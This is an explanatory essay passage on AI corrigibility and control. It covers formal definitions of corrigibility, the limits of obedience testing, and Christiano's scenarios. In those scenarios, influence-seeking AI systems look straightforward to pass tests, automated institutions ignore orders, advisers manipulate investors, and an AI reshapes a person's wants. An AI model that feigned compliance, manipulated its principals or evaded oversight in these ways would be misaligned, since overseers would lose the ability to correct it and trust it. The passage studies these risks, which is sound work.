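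Formal definitions of control also have one part that is easier to check than the other. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. They precisely define one version of corrigibility and show that it implies proper shutdown behaviour, protects people's autonomy and avoids harm to the user. An overseer can usually see whether the system followed an instruction, but she will find it much harder to tell whether the system influenced her choice of instruction.

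Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, separates control into deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth and having little impact on the world, all of which take strict priority over the task. Nayebi proves that a system with these priorities would behave correctly in a simple game about an off switch, even if it could see only part of the situation. But a principal with a real system has to find out whether it has these priorities. She can test her access to the switch by pressing it, but she would need to know the facts about her database already to test whether the system tells the truth about it.

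Tests of obedience are still worthwhile, and one set of inspectors could run them for millions of users, since nearly everyone wants to be able to stop their AI system. The inspectors would learn most from ordering the system to do things it would not otherwise have done. A system that ignored 3% of such orders would have only about a 5% chance of obeying 100 in a row. But the results apply only to orders like the ones tested. A system that obeys an inspector who cancels a minor task may not obey a government that tries to shut it down for good.

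In the second part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano explains why tests might mislead. If people give more influence to AI systems that seem straightforward, then seeming straightforward becomes a good strategy for any system that seeks influence. He did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but any it did produce might behave well for years, until people could no longer recover from a widespread failure. He also imagines a quieter ending, in which military leaders one day find that the automated institutions beneath them ignore an order, and that their attempts to respond depend on those same institutions.

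The investors in his story lose control even though no one ignores their orders. They own shares in profitable companies, so measured by their wealth on paper they are as powerful as ever. But when they try to use the money to affect the world, their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

A system could also leave people in control but change what they want. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who cares only about paperclips and picks a ten-second advertisement for a woman to watch. Five years later, the woman decides paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. She never notices anything wrong, and if asked, she would say she was doing exactly what she wanted.

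Christiano and colleagues hope to protect her without anyone having to understand how the advertisement works. Before she saw it, she would not have cared which of many advertisements she watched. An AI system could predict what she would think after each one, and almost every version of her would think a life of making paperclips was bad. The system could then side with the majority, although the majority can be wrong. For example, if people slowly went mad in any air but their usual kind, most versions of her in other atmospheres would be mad, and the system should listen to the sane exception. They would therefore give more weight to conditions like those in which people have always lived. They describe this approach as their current best guess. It works only if the AI system can predict what she would think in situations she will never experience.
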